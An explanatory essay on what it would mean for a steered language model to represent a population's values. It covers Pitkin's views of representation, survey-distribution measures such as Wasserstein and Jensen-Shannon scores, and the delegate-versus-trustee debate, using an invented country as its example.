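# What it would mean for an AI system to faithfully represent a population's values

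## What "representing a population" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by estimating which words are likely to follow the text so far. Developers can steer such a model towards the values of a particular country, culture or group, and they, or the government that hired them, may then say that the model "represents" those people. The word has a long history in statistics, philosophy and politics, and people can use it to make quite different claims, any of which can be true while the others are false. They may mean that the model's answers resemble the group's answers, that the model does something on the group's behalf, that it serves as the group's emblem, or that it holds a position the group gave it.

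The government of an invented country of ten million people commissions a steered model, a language model that developers prompt or train to answer in line with a given population's values. In a national survey, 40% strongly agree that the law should oblige grown children to support their ageing parents, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree. The government announces that the finished model represents the people of the country. What would make that true?

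Suppose researchers put the survey question to the model a thousand times. It might answer "strongly agree" every time, which is the most common answer in the country, though 60% of people did not choose it. It might give the four answers 400, 300, 200 and 100 times. Or the developers might have built it to do something else, such as advise officials on a support law that the 70% would recognise as theirs and the 30% could accept. People could reasonably call any of these models representative, but they would mean different things by it.

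### Three uses of the word

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace statisticians' use of the term "representative sample" to the late nineteenth century. In 1895 the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a carefully chosen part of a population could yield an "approximate miniature" of the whole, including its variation and extremes as well as its averages. Some of his colleagues thought this dangerous. Once the idea was accepted, statisticians argued over what made a sample representative: a match with the population on known characteristics such as occupation and region, or a random procedure in which no one's preferences could affect the selection. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper helped to establish random methods. It also applied the word "representative" to the method instead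 of the sample. In this sense, a representative method can produce a lopsided sample, as long as statisticians know each person's chance of selection and weight the answers accordingly.

"Representative" can also mean typical. Helen and Robert Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, for their 1929 study *Middletown* partly because they wanted a city as representative as possible of American life, and they left the town's Black residents out of their results. A single typical case doesn't show how a population varies. In the invented country, the model that always answers "strongly agree" is representative in roughly the Lynds' sense, while the model that splits its answers 400/300/200/100 is representative in Kiaer's.

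Even a good sample gives the people in it no say over what happens next. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with the crop reports of the US Department of Agriculture. From the 1860s, the department relied on volunteers of good judgement to report on the harvest in their area. When doubts arose about the reports' accuracy in the 1920s, it began asking farmers only about their own farms, and later it turned to probability sampling. Farmers went from speaking for their area to serving as examples of the wider population. The figures now served government planning more than the farmers themselves, and the department's long relationships with its reporters ended. George Gallup conflated being sampled with having a say when he promoted his opinion polls in the 1930s and 1940s as miniature electorates and "sampling referenda" that would restore the voice of the common man. The polls were closely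 linked to market research and served businesses, newspapers and parties.

Iris Marion Young (2006) accepts that a randomly drawn panel may well reproduce the range of outlooks in a society, but argues that its members are not political representatives, because no institution or activity connects them to a constituency. She makes this argument in *Representação política, identidade e minorias*, the Portuguese translation of a chapter from her *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000).

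Engineers and philosophers of mind use "representation" to mean a state inside a system that stands for something in the world. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) starts from the philosopher C. S. Peirce's division of signs into icons, indices and symbols. An icon, such as a portrait, resembles what it stands for. An index has a causal link to it, as smoke has to fire. A symbol, such as a word, stands for it by convention alone. The liquid in a thermometer is an index of temperature. A rock also warms up, but only the thermometer can be wrong about the temperature, because indicating temperature is its function.

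In a language model, the internal states are patterns of numbers. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) uses "represent" in this sense when it argues that current models have no internal representation of institutional purpose and responsibility, because training treats a judge's ruling and a forum post about sentencing alike, as text whose next word the model must predict. The paper is about democracy, but this claim is about what a model has learned, not whom it might speak for. A model trained on the invented country's newspapers probably contains patterns that track opinion about ageing parents, but those patterns don't make it speak for the country's people, any more than patterns for chess openings would make it speak for chess players.

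The government has something closer to political representation in mind. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the usual starting point, defines representing as making "present again" something that is absent. This definition is too general to decide the government's case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, it is also too general for politics, where the concept has several dimensions that sometimes contradict one another.

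*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (Fossen, 2019) distinguishes acting on someone's behalf from portraying them as something. A lawyer does both when she represents her client in court and, in her closing statement, represents him as an innocent bystander. The first relation involves only the lawyer and the client, while the second also involves what she portrays him as. German has separate verbs for these, *vertreten* and *darstellen*, but English uses "represent" for both. "The model represents our citizens" can therefore mean that it acts for them in a consultation or that it portrays them as, say, people who put family duty first. Either can happen without the other, since a lawyer can act for a client she describes badly and a journalist can describe him perfectly without acting for him.

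### How developers steer a model

Given a question and a list of options, a language model assigns each option a probability. If researchers ask the question repeatedly and allow some randomness in the choice of words, the share of answers that falls on each option is the model's response distribution. A population's response distribution is the share of people who choose each option. For the question about parents, those shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent.

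The easiest way to steer a model is prompting. Developers put instructions or information before the question, such as "answer as a resident of this country", a sketch of one resident (a widow of 68 with two children in the capital), or the survey results themselves. This leaves the model's internal numbers unchanged, and the effect lasts only as long as the prompt is there. Further training, often called fine-tuning, changes those numbers. Developers gather examples of the answers they want, such as survey responses paired with the respondents' profiles, and adjust the numbers in many small steps until similar answers become more probable. The change carries over into every later conversation. Developers can also use both methods together.

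Researchers have tried to use AI to represent populations of very different sizes, starting with a single person. Jarrett and colleagues, in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), fine-tuned models to stand in for specific individuals within a group. They used a payoff model as a proxy and left human validation to future work, so their results cannot show that the people represented would have accepted their stand-ins. Lazar and Manuali, in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), describe a similar project by Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues, who used survey data from the 2022 Brazilian election to train models to predict a person's political preferences, so that the model could take that person's place in a collective decision.

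*Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023) reviews models that represent a whole subpopulation. Developers select the variables that matter, tune the model to approximate the group's characteristics and, in public deployments, may let members of the group comment on its output. Representing many people instead of one adds a difficulty, which *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes using the example of political parties. Members' views must be combined into a collective representation without reducing the diversity among them.

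The government in the example could therefore order ten million digital stand-ins or a single model for everyone, and could use prompting, training or both in either case. With any of these techniques, somebody still has to decide whether training should reward the most common answer, the right spread of answers or useful advice, and whoever decides is already taking a view on what it means to represent the country.

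### Pitkin's four views

Pitkin studied how people use the word "representation" and found four main "views" of it in political thought. Each view except one implies its own test of a good representative.

| View | What makes something a representative | Standard of success | Applied to the steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | It resembles the represented | Accuracy of the resemblance | Do its answers fall close to 40/30/20/10? |
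| Substantive | It acts for the represented | Whether what it brings about serves their wishes or interests | When it advises on the support law, do the ten million get a law that serves them? |
| Symbolic | It stands for the represented as an emblem | How far the represented accept it | Do citizens regard it as theirs? |
| Formal | It holds a recognised position, through authorisation and accountability | None for how well it performs; one can ask only whether it holds the position legitimately and whether the represented can sanction it | Who gave it standing to speak for the country, and can citizens correct it or have it withdrawn? |

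Unlike the other views, the formal view identifies who holds the office but gives no standard for judging how well they do the job. Theorists disagree about how to apply the substantive standard, since some equate people's interests with their expressed preferences and others appeal to what is good for people, whatever they prefer. The old debate over whether representatives should be delegates, who follow people's wishes, or trustees, who use their own judgement, is part of this disagreement.

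A model can do well on one row and badly on another. Suppose the developers' model reproduces the survey results exactly, but the public finds it ridiculous and parliament never discusses it. It is an excellent representative by the descriptive standard, but it fails the symbolic standard and is not a representative at all on the formal view. Conversely, parliament could hold a proper debate, keep the power to switch the model off, and give official standing to a model that always returns "strongly agree". That model would meet the formal standard but poorly resemble the population.

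Pitkin left open how the four fit together. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she compared the concept to a complicated structure in a dark enclosure, and theorists to photographers who each take a flash picture of it from a different angle. This suggests that the four are partial pictures of a single object. Elsewhere she dwelt on conflicts. She wrote that descriptive representation leaves "no room for representation as accountability" because it treats representing as a matter of what someone is like, whereas people answer for what they do. She also called the concept paradoxical because the represented have to be present and not present at the same time.

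Young, who builds on Pitkin, also finds that Pitkin never fully worked out how to bring the views together. Young suggests thinking of representation as a relationship over time that moves back and forth between people authorising a representative and holding that representative to account.

The question matters for the steered model. If representation has one structure, a model that merely resembles the country has only part of it, and citizens may fairly ask for the rest. If "representation" is a name for a family of four separate things, the same model may fully represent the country in one of those senses. Pitkin did think that people could settle some of their disputes by making clear which view they had in mind, and that they need to know the context to know what the word means.

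### The parts of a representative relationship

Whichever view one takes, a claim to represent has gaps to fill. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists seven components that political representation has on almost any account. In the invented country they come out like this:

- the party that represents: the model, though one could also say the government that deploys it or the company that built it;
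- the party it represents: ten million people, or the adults among them, or those whom the survey reached;
- what it represents about them, for example their opinions on family duty;
- the activity, which might be answering questions, drafting a bill or arguing a case;
- the setting, such as a ministry, a school or an international negotiation;
- the audience before which this happens, perhaps officials, perhaps a foreign company that wants to know what "the country" thinks;
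- whatever gets left out.

The earlier version of the entry had five components and did not include the activity or the audience. Both additions matter for a model, which may do very different things for very different audiences on the same day. The last item always applies, because every model leaves something out. A model that always answers "strongly agree" leaves out the 30% who disagree, but even one that matches the survey perfectly leaves out people's reasons and every question the survey didn't ask.

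The list also has no separate place for the person who makes the claim. Michael Saward, a theorist who treats representation as a kind of claim-making, includes one in a scheme that Fossen sets out. In this scheme, a maker presents a subject to an audience as standing for an object, which relates to a referent. For instance, a pundit may tell viewers that a certain party speaks for the elderly. The pundit is the maker and the party is the subject. The object is the elderly as the pundit pictures them, a bloc with common interests, and the referent is elderly people themselves, however anyone pictures them. In the invented country, the government is the maker and the model is the subject. The object is a people with a certain attitude to its parents, and the referent is ten million individuals who may or may not recognise themselves in it.

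### Opinions, interests and perspectives

The word "values" is too imprecise to specify what the model is supposed to represent about these individuals. Young distinguishes three aspects of a person that a representative can represent. Interests are whatever affects people's prospects in life or an organisation's goals, that is, the resources and freedoms they need to achieve their ends. Opinions are the principles, values and priorities on which people base their judgements about which policies to follow and which ends to seek. Perspectives are the experiences, questions and assumptions that people bring to a discussion because of their position in society. A perspective affects where someone's reasoning starts but does not determine what they conclude.

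One of her examples is the *Pittsburgh Courier*, an African American weekly. Its opinion pages ranged from the libertarian far right to the socialist far left, and the people it wrote about had interests that sometimes conflicted, yet it plainly covered events from an African American perspective. Another is the case of Robert Packwood, a US senator whom several aides accused of sexual harassment in 1992. Many senators were reluctant to hold hearings, but women from both chambers of Congress together demanded that the Senate investigate. Though they differed in their politics and had no common view of whether he was guilty, they shared a sense of how serious the charge was, which many of their male colleagues seemed at first not to grasp.

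Imagine a woman of fifty in the invented country. She strongly agrees with the proposed law because of her opinion that children owe their parents care. The law is against her interest, since it would cost her a good part of her salary. She already does the nursing among her siblings, so her first question is whether sons or daughters would end up with the work, which the survey did not ask. Young holds that the three aspects are logically independent, so nobody can infer this woman's opinions or interests from her position in society. The distinctions are not perfectly sharp, though. Melissa Williams, another theorist of group representation, objected that a shared perspective helps set the limits within which people can interpret their interests at all, and Young granted that it gives them a frame for working out what their interests are.

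Values fall under opinions in this scheme. The claim that a model represents a population's *values* is therefore narrower than the claim that it represents the population, because it does not cover interests or perspectives. A value also differs from a survey answer. "Agree" is a judgement about a law, which one person may reach from a belief in filial duty and another from a wish to spare the taxpayer. The 30% in the table of results includes both.

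### Positions on what would make the claim true

Anyone who defends or doubts the government's announcement relies on some view of what would make it true. The main candidates are these:

- Resemblance is enough. The model represents the ten million if its response distribution comes close to theirs on this question and others, given some agreed measure of distance.
- The model has to act for people. Those who hold this view divide over whether it should carry out what people say they want or do what is best for them.
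- The model represents the country in the way a flag does, provided that citizens accept it as standing for them.
- Nothing represents a people politically without authorisation, the process that gives a representative its standing, and accountability, which means a duty to explain oneself to the represented and their power to sanction or remove. A model that matched every survey ever taken would, on this view, be a very good description.
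- An audience can create a representative. The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls this audience conferral: if officials or journalists treat the model as speaking for the country, it acquires that role in fact, whether or not anybody in the country asked for it.

On another view, what counts as representing a population depends on how the model is used, so a tool for pretesting survey questions needs only to resemble the population, while a model that takes part in a public consultation needs authority from the population. Someone who holds this view would want to know what the government plans to do with the model before judging whether the announcement is true.

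## Matching the spread of opinion in a population

The view that resemblance is enough is much older than opinion polling. In a speech to the Estates of Provence in 1789, Mirabeau compared a representative body to a scale map, which keeps the proportions of the land in each part and in the whole. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a newsletter essay that applies Pitkin's book to current proposals about AI, connects this image with later arguments for proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote. Mirabeau did not support that system, but its advocates wanted something similar, an assembly that would be "the most exact possible image of the country".

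Someone has to choose which features of a population to represent. For a parliament, these might be party and region, and for a steered model, the questions in a survey. Once the features are chosen, advocates of proportional representation want the parliament or model to match the population's proportions on each one.

### Why the proportions matter

The best argument for this demand is about minorities. Louwerse and Andeweg (2020), in *Measuring representation*, link the ways political scientists compare voters with parliaments to two traditions of democratic thought. In the majoritarian tradition, policy should be what most people want. If opinion runs along a single scale, every majority includes the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other. A parliament therefore does well when its own median member agrees with the median voter. The liberal or consensual tradition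 places more emphasis on preventing tyranny, including tyranny by a majority. On this view, minorities need a place in policymaking, and they get one when parliament contains the same spread of views as the electorate.

Two groups can have the same average and very different spreads. Louwerse and Andeweg cite a Dutch case from 1971 involving three religious parties that later merged. On a seven-point scale of positions on abortion, the parties' voters averaged 3.76 and their members of parliament averaged 3.57. The members seem representative by their average, but almost 45% of the voters placed themselves at one of the two extremes and none of the members did. The middle also becomes ambiguous when politics has more than one dimension. Across 215 governments in 11 countries, the party in the middle on the main dimension differed from the party in the middle on the second dimension in 56.7%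 of cases.

In the invented country, the median citizen "agrees" with the support law. A model that always answered "agree" would match the median but never express the view of the 30% who disagree. A model whose answers matched the spread of opinion would express that view in three answers out of ten. Its developers would also not have to decide who is right about ageing parents, which nobody has authorised them to do.

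### Two measures for language models

In 2023 two teams measured how closely language models met this ideal. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compiled OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter, excluding refusals. They then compared these response distributions with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

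Their measure of difference is the Wasserstein distance. Number the options 1 to 4 in order and picture each distribution as four piles of earth. The distance is the least work that turns one set of piles into the other, where work means the amount of earth multiplied by the number of steps it travels. With $N$ options the largest possible distance is $N-1$, so for a model's distribution $P$ and a population's distribution $Q$ the score on one question is

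$$1 - \frac{W(P,Q)}{N-1}$$

and the overall score is the average across questions. It runs from 0 to 1. Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because the answers to survey questions usually have an order. If everyone in a group answered "a great deal", a model that always said "a fair amount" would be nearer to them than one that always said "not at all", but many common measures would rate both models as equally wrong.

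A model that always says "strongly agree" has all its answers on the first option. To match the country's 40/30/20/10, 30% of them must move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps. The total distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0, which gives a score of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that spreads its answers evenly has 25% on each option, which is 15 points too many on "strongly disagree" and 5 too many on "disagree". Moving the 15 points three steps and the 5 points one step gives a distance of 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 and a score of 0.83. An exact match needs no movement and scores 1.

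So a model that spreads its answers evenly across the four options scores higher than one that always gives the country's most common answer, because the country is divided. To match the country's distribution, 60% of the single-answer model's responses would have to change, but only a fifth of the evenly spread model's would. In a country where 90% strongly agreed and the other 10% agreed, the single-answer model would score higher, with 0.97 to the even spread's 0.53. A fairly high score against a divided population is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured anything specific to that population.

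None of the nine models matched the American public well. Each of the 60 demographic groups resembled the public as a whole more closely than any model did, and for most models the gap was about as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models that developers had trained on human feedback tended to do worse than those without this training. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was the most extreme case, typically putting more than 99% of its probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues found that it had converged on the most common views of liberals and moderates, so that its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. This model would have seemed highly representative of Democrats in a test that compared only the most common answers.

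When the team broke the scores down by political ideology and income, the small base model ada scored highest for every group, from very conservative to very liberal and from poorest to richest. Probabilities that were merely closer to even would produce the same pattern, and ada is unlikely to have represented every group's opinions best.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried steering the models by prompting them to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group in the prompt, but they still matched some groups better than others. The team intended its scores for finding failures and warned developers against optimising them blindly, since a model that matched a group perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices.

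The second measure covers many countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, gathered 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs around the world. They called this collection GlobalOpinionQA and scored a model from the AI company Anthropic by one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. To calculate that distance, one first averages the two distributions to get a halfway distribution $M$, then measures how far each of them lies from it:

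$$JS(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad D(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

Here $p_i$ and $m_i$ are the shares that $P$ and $M$ give to option $i$. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no option in common. It takes no account of the order of the options, and this can change which model wins:

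| The model's answers | Wasserstein distance | Score with Wasserstein | Score with Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "strongly agree" | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Always "agree" | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 25% on each option | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 40/30/20/10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

"Agree" scores better than "strongly agree" on the Wasserstein measure because it is closer to people's answers on average, but worse on the Jensen-Shannon measure because fewer people chose it. The even spread scores better than either single answer on both measures.

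Durmus and colleagues found that, by default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers closest to those of people who speak these languages. Asking how someone from a named country would respond moved the answers towards that country's, but could also produce a stereotype of its population. For example, about 31% of Russians say sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable and 42% say it is acceptable. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model gave a probability of 73.9% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable".

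### The same yardstick for parliaments

Political scientists had already built a version of the OpinionQA measure to compare legislators with voters. Golder and Stramski (2010), in *Ideological congruence and electoral institutions*, add up each group's shares along the scale and measure the area between the two cumulative curves. For the invented country, the cumulative shares are 40, 70, 90 and 100%. For the model that always answers "strongly agree", they are 100% at every point. The gaps are 60, 30, 10 and 0 percentage points, which add up to 100 points, or 1.0, the same as the Wasserstein distance.

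The area and the distance are identical whenever the options lie on one line at equal intervals, because the gap at the boundary between two neighbouring options is the share of earth that has to cross that boundary, and each crossing is one step of work. OpinionQA only rescales the result, reverses it so that higher is better, and averages it over questions. Louwerse and Andeweg liken Golder and Stramski's measure to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard statistical comparison of two samples, but that test uses only the largest gap, which here would be 0.6.

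In *A New Measure of Congruence*, Lupu, Selios and Warner (2017) later brought the distance itself into political science under its computer-science name, the Earth Mover's Distance. They wanted to compare voters and politicians on several dimensions at once, and cumulative curves are not enough for that.

An older approach compares many citizens with one representative. In 1978 the political scientist Christopher Achen proposed three measures, which he called proximity, centrism and responsiveness. Proximity is the average distance between the representative and each citizen. Achen squared the distances, but *Electoral Systems and Citizen-Elite Ideological Congruence* (Golder and Ferland, 2018) describes a version that does not. In that version, proximity equals the Wasserstein distance for any model that always gives the same answer. In the invented country, citizens' average distance from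 "strongly agree" is exactly 1.0 steps.

This kind of measure favours representatives whose constituents agree with one another. Centrism corrects for that by removing the spread among citizens, which leaves the squared gap between the representative and the average citizen. The country's average answer is exactly 2, or "agree", so a model that always answers "agree" is perfectly centrist, although 70% of people gave a different answer. Responsiveness is whether representatives' positions shift with their constituents' positions from district to district. The equivalent for steered models would be whether their answers shift between countries by about as much as the countries differ.

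Researchers now also apply the many-to-one approach to models. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) takes the majority answer from repeated calls to a model and scores it against each survey respondent's answer. Across ten models, average agreement with Europeans ranged from 0.581 to 0.745. These scores measure whose answers a model's usual answer matches, and they cannot reward a model for reproducing disagreement. A model will score higher in a country where people mostly agree than in a divided one, even if it is equally good at finding the middle of opinion in both.

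Political scientists use the same arithmetic but draw a different conclusion from it. According to Golder and Ferland, they have usually counted closeness between citizens and politicians as substantive representation, because they care whether representatives do what citizens want. Legislators' opinions bear on this because legislators vote, but a model's survey answers lead to no vote, so the same score shows only that its answers resemble the population's. Even in parliaments, a matching spread of opinion may not be reflected in decisions. Golder and Stramski found that countries with proportional electoral systems had more representative legislatures than majoritarian ones, but not governments that were substantively closer to the citizens.

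### How close prompting and fine-tuning come

The models in the 2023 studies are now several generations old. Later work has found that results depend heavily on how researchers obtain the distribution. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compares two methods. One reads the probabilities of the answer letters, which determine the model's reply, and the paper calls the result the behaviour distribution. The other asks the model to write out its estimate of the percentages for the group, which the paper calls the knowledge distribution.

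The team prompted three openly available models to answer as typical members of 66 countries and regions. The written percentages scored between 0.84 and 0.88 on the OpinionQA formula, and the probabilities scored between 0.77 and 0.80. The two methods were about equally good at identifying the most common human answer, so the written percentages scored higher because their spread was closer to that of human answers. The probabilities were concentrated on one or two options, while the written percentages were spread somewhat more evenly than real opinion.

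A flat distribution can score well just by being flat, as with the four-sided die. One of the three models, OLMo-3.1-32B, had seen virtually no Mongolian text in training. When Liu and colleagues asked it for percentages without naming any country, its answers fitted only one of the 66 countries and regions better than Mongolia. They attribute this to Mongolian opinion being spread almost evenly across the options.

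They also found that the most common answer in the written percentages differed from the model's own most likely reply on 37% of questions. A government could therefore publish an excellent score based on the written percentages even if no user would ever receive their most common answer. To address this, the team mixes the written percentages with the distribution of the model's own replies, which makes the score reflect those replies better but doesn't change them. Across six models and three sets of questions, the mixture's most common answer matched the model's most likely reply 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for the written percentages alone. The average distance from human opinion, measured as the share of answers that would have to change, rose from 28.8% to 33.8%.

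Researchers can also simulate a group by giving the model one respondent's profile at a time and averaging the answers. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compares several ways of getting these answers from a model and finds that how closely they match individual respondents' answers depends strongly on the method. A score therefore reflects both the model and the method used to question it.

Fine-tuning can bring a model's answer probabilities closer to survey results. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model, Llama-3.2 1B, on part of the OpinionQA collection, using the full distribution of human answers to each question as the target. On questions the model had not seen, the mean Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Rescaling all the model's probabilities by a single factor, chosen to fit the survey data, achieved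 more than half of that improvement without any training, reducing the mean distance to 0.17. This rescaling changes how concentrated the probabilities are without changing which answer is most likely.

*AlignSurvey* (2025) reports a similar gain on a broader set of survey tasks, with fine-tuning roughly halving the models' Wasserstein distance. How useful such a result is depends on what data the developers had. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) separates two cases. In the first, developers have already collected a few answers to the new question and train the model on them to extend a small poll. In the second, they have no answers and rely on what the model learned from different questions or different people. The model then replaces the poll, and nobody has asked the population about the new question.

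Training a model to match opinions can also affect how it handles other topics, tasks and groups. Jo found that improvement on one topic carried over to another only where the two were related, as politics is to trust in institutions. A model that he trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its ability to write creatively. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, worked with 63 profiles of people from the United States, Poland and China, defined by country, sex, age and education. They fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik-11B on the five profiles it matched worst. The match improved for all five, and the overall mismatch fell by 16.8%. But the worst-matched profiles, which had been American before fine-tuning, were now elderly Chinese. Protecting minorities by matching distributions therefore requires checking every group again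 after each round of training.

### One user, one reply

All these scores compare distributions, but a person who asks a model a question gets one reply. Many systems return the most likely answer. A model whose probabilities perfectly matched the population's 40/30/20/10 split would then return "strongly agree" every time, just like the model that scored 0.67. Developers need another method to pass the spread on to users.

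They could have the model pick a view at random, in proportion to the share of people who hold it. Over a million conversations, its answers would match the country's opinions almost exactly. This is what matching a response distribution literally means, and researchers call it distributional pluralism. But no individual user sees the match. An official who asks once has a one in ten chance of hearing "strongly disagree", with no sign that this is the smallest group's opinion, and could ask again and hear the opposite.

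The model could instead list the views that people hold. Every reply then includes everyone's view, including that of the 10%, which makes this attractive to anyone who cares mainly about minorities being heard. But the reader can't tell how common each view is, because a view held by one person in ten gets the same space as a view held by four in ten.

The remaining option is for the model to describe the split, for example by saying that 40% strongly agree and 30% agree. This fits into one reply and keeps the proportions, and the comparison by Liu and colleagues suggests that models are better at this than at varying their own answers in the right proportions. But the description has to be accurate. In the Russian example, Durmus and colleagues received a reply saying that most Russians would see sex between unmarried adults as unacceptable, when fewer than a third did. A model that describes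 the split also no longer resembles the population. It reports the population's opinions, and where a survey exists, a published table of results would serve the same purpose.

For a ministry that wants to know what people think, a correct description is the best of the three. None of them is enough when the reply has to be a decision, because the invented country will either have a support law or not, however opinion is divided. Parliaments face the same difficulty. Louwerse and Andeweg point out that the spread of preferences must eventually become a policy, and that one side's gain may be the other's loss. They think it is closer to wishful thinking than to logic to hope that deliberation in a parliament that matches the population will then arrive at the common good.

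### Information about people and action for them

Pitkin objected that if representing means resembling, as the descriptive view holds, then a representative's work consists of "giving information about the represented", and a good representative is one who gives accurate information. Such a representative has no authority to commit anyone to anything, and no room for leadership or new ideas, because the job is only to reflect opinions that people already have. On this view, what the legislature does with those opinions doesn't affect how well it represents. Pitkin thought this was why theorists who favour resemblance so often say that an assembly should talk and deliberate, and leave governing to others.

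Programmable Mutter adds that this limitation can suit those in charge. Its example is OpenAI's invitation for experiments in which broadly representative groups would discuss how AI should behave. The results would not be binding, at least at first. The public had not delegated anything to these groups, and the groups would not report back to the public. The company could ignore any conclusion it found inconvenient. The invented government could do the same with a perfectly matched model, by quoting the 70% when that helped and leaving out the 30%.

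Defenders of proportional representation can answer Pitkin that members of parliament vote as well as talk, so matching determines who gets to act. Defenders of a steered model that only answers questions can't give that reply, but they have a better one, which is that much of what people want from such a model is information. A company that wants to know how a product name will sound abroad doesn't need anyone to act for the population. It needs the model to do only what Pitkin says a mirror does, so accuracy is the right standard for this use.

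Information also matters to those who do act. An official who drafts the support law after hearing "strongly agree" a thousand times has no reason to look for people who would object, so she can neither follow their wishes nor weigh their interests. If she saw the correct split, she could still ignore the 30%, but she could no longer claim that she didn't know about them. This is a strong argument against a model that returns only the most common answer, and Pitkin's objection does not weaken it.

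The argument depends on someone other than the model taking action. If the government asks the model to draft the law, the four percentages provide little guidance. The draft could require every adult child to provide care, exempt the poor, or fund care through taxes and ask children only to visit. Each version is compatible with the 40/30/20/10 split, and people who gave the same survey answer could want different versions.

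## Acting for people: following their wishes or serving their interests

On the substantive view of representation, a draft of the support law should be judged by how well it serves people. A model that helps write the law can serve them well or badly even if nobody has compared its survey answers with theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Pitkin's formulation of this view, that representing means "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to ...".

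Following people's wishes can conflict with serving their interests. Suppose most citizens want children to pay the full cost of their parents' care, and good evidence shows that such a law would drive many of the same citizens into debt. A model drafting the law must either harm their interests by writing what they want or override their wishes by writing something gentler. Pitkin's account requires a representative to act in people's interest, but also treats those people as able to judge for themselves, so the representative must act in a way they do not object to. They need not have asked for each thing it does, but their wishes must be able to make a difference, and no serious conflict between them and the representative should persist.

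### Madison and Burke

Theorists usually associate the delegate, who follows people's wishes, with James Madison, and the trustee, who uses independent judgement, with Edmund Burke.

In *Federalist 10* (1787), an essay defending the proposed US constitution, Madison wrote that every developed nation divides into landed, manufacturing, mercantile and other interests, and that the main task of legislation is to regulate them. He argued that nobody may judge their own case, yet legislators constantly decide questions in which they or their supporters have a stake. In the invented country, ageing parents and their grown children would both be judging their own case. Madison also warned that enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge. If a country can't count on wise leaders, it is safer to tie representatives to the varied preferences of a large population, where no single faction easily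 dominates. But he also hoped that an elected body would refine and enlarge the public's views, so he was not a pure delegate theorist.

Just after the voters of Bristol elected him in 1774, Burke told them that their wishes should have great weight with him and that he should always put their interest before his own. But he said a representative also owes people his judgement, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Burke saw Parliament as the assembly of one nation with one interest. If Bristol ever had an interest or a hasty opinion plainly opposed to the good of everyone else, he said, its member should be no more willing than any other to act on it (text as reprinted in The Founders' Constitution). By 1780 he had no chance of re-election in Bristol, and he withdrew.

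Rehfeld (2009) argued in *Representation Rethought* that this debate treats three distinctions as one. A representative may aim at the good of all or of a part, rely on its own judgement or someone else's, and be more or less responsive to sanctions, such as losing the next election. These can vary separately, which gives eight types of representative instead of two. Burke aimed at the good of the nation, relied on his own judgement and did not respond to the threat of defeat. A lawyer also relies on her own judgement, but she aims only at her client's good and can lose the client.

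For a steered model, these are separate design decisions. Its developers could have it argue for one citizen or advise on what is best for all ten million, and in either case it could take people's stated views as given or form its own assessment. The model cannot be voted out of office, though the company that built it may have a contract to lose. The woman of fifty who strongly agrees with the support law, although it would cost her part of her salary, shows why a model's aims need to be distinguished from whose judgement it relies on. A model that follows her answer relies on her judgement of what is good for the country, so it does not serve her own finances.

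### What people want and what is good for them

Burke could claim to know Bristol's interest better than its voters did because he saw interests as objective facts about the country, which an intelligent member of parliament could study without asking anyone what they wanted. Pitkin explains in *The Concept of Representation* that the interests Burke had in mind were mostly economic and "unattached" to particular people. He spoke of the agricultural interest, but hardly ever of the interests of individual farmers.

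Most people now think of interests as belonging to someone. In *The inter-est between us*, Cohen (2022) follows Pitkin in using the word "in" to separate two senses of the term. Healthcare may be *in* a woman's interest, meaning that it is good for her, or she may have an interest *in* having healthcare, meaning that she wants it. Philosophers call these objective and subjective interests. A smoker, for example, may have an objective interest in quitting without wanting to quit. Brian Barry, a political philosopher, proposed a definition between the two, that a policy is in someone's interest if it increases their opportunities to get what they want, whatever they want. On his definition, an outsider can be right about which law would help a person get what she wants, but only she can say what she wants.

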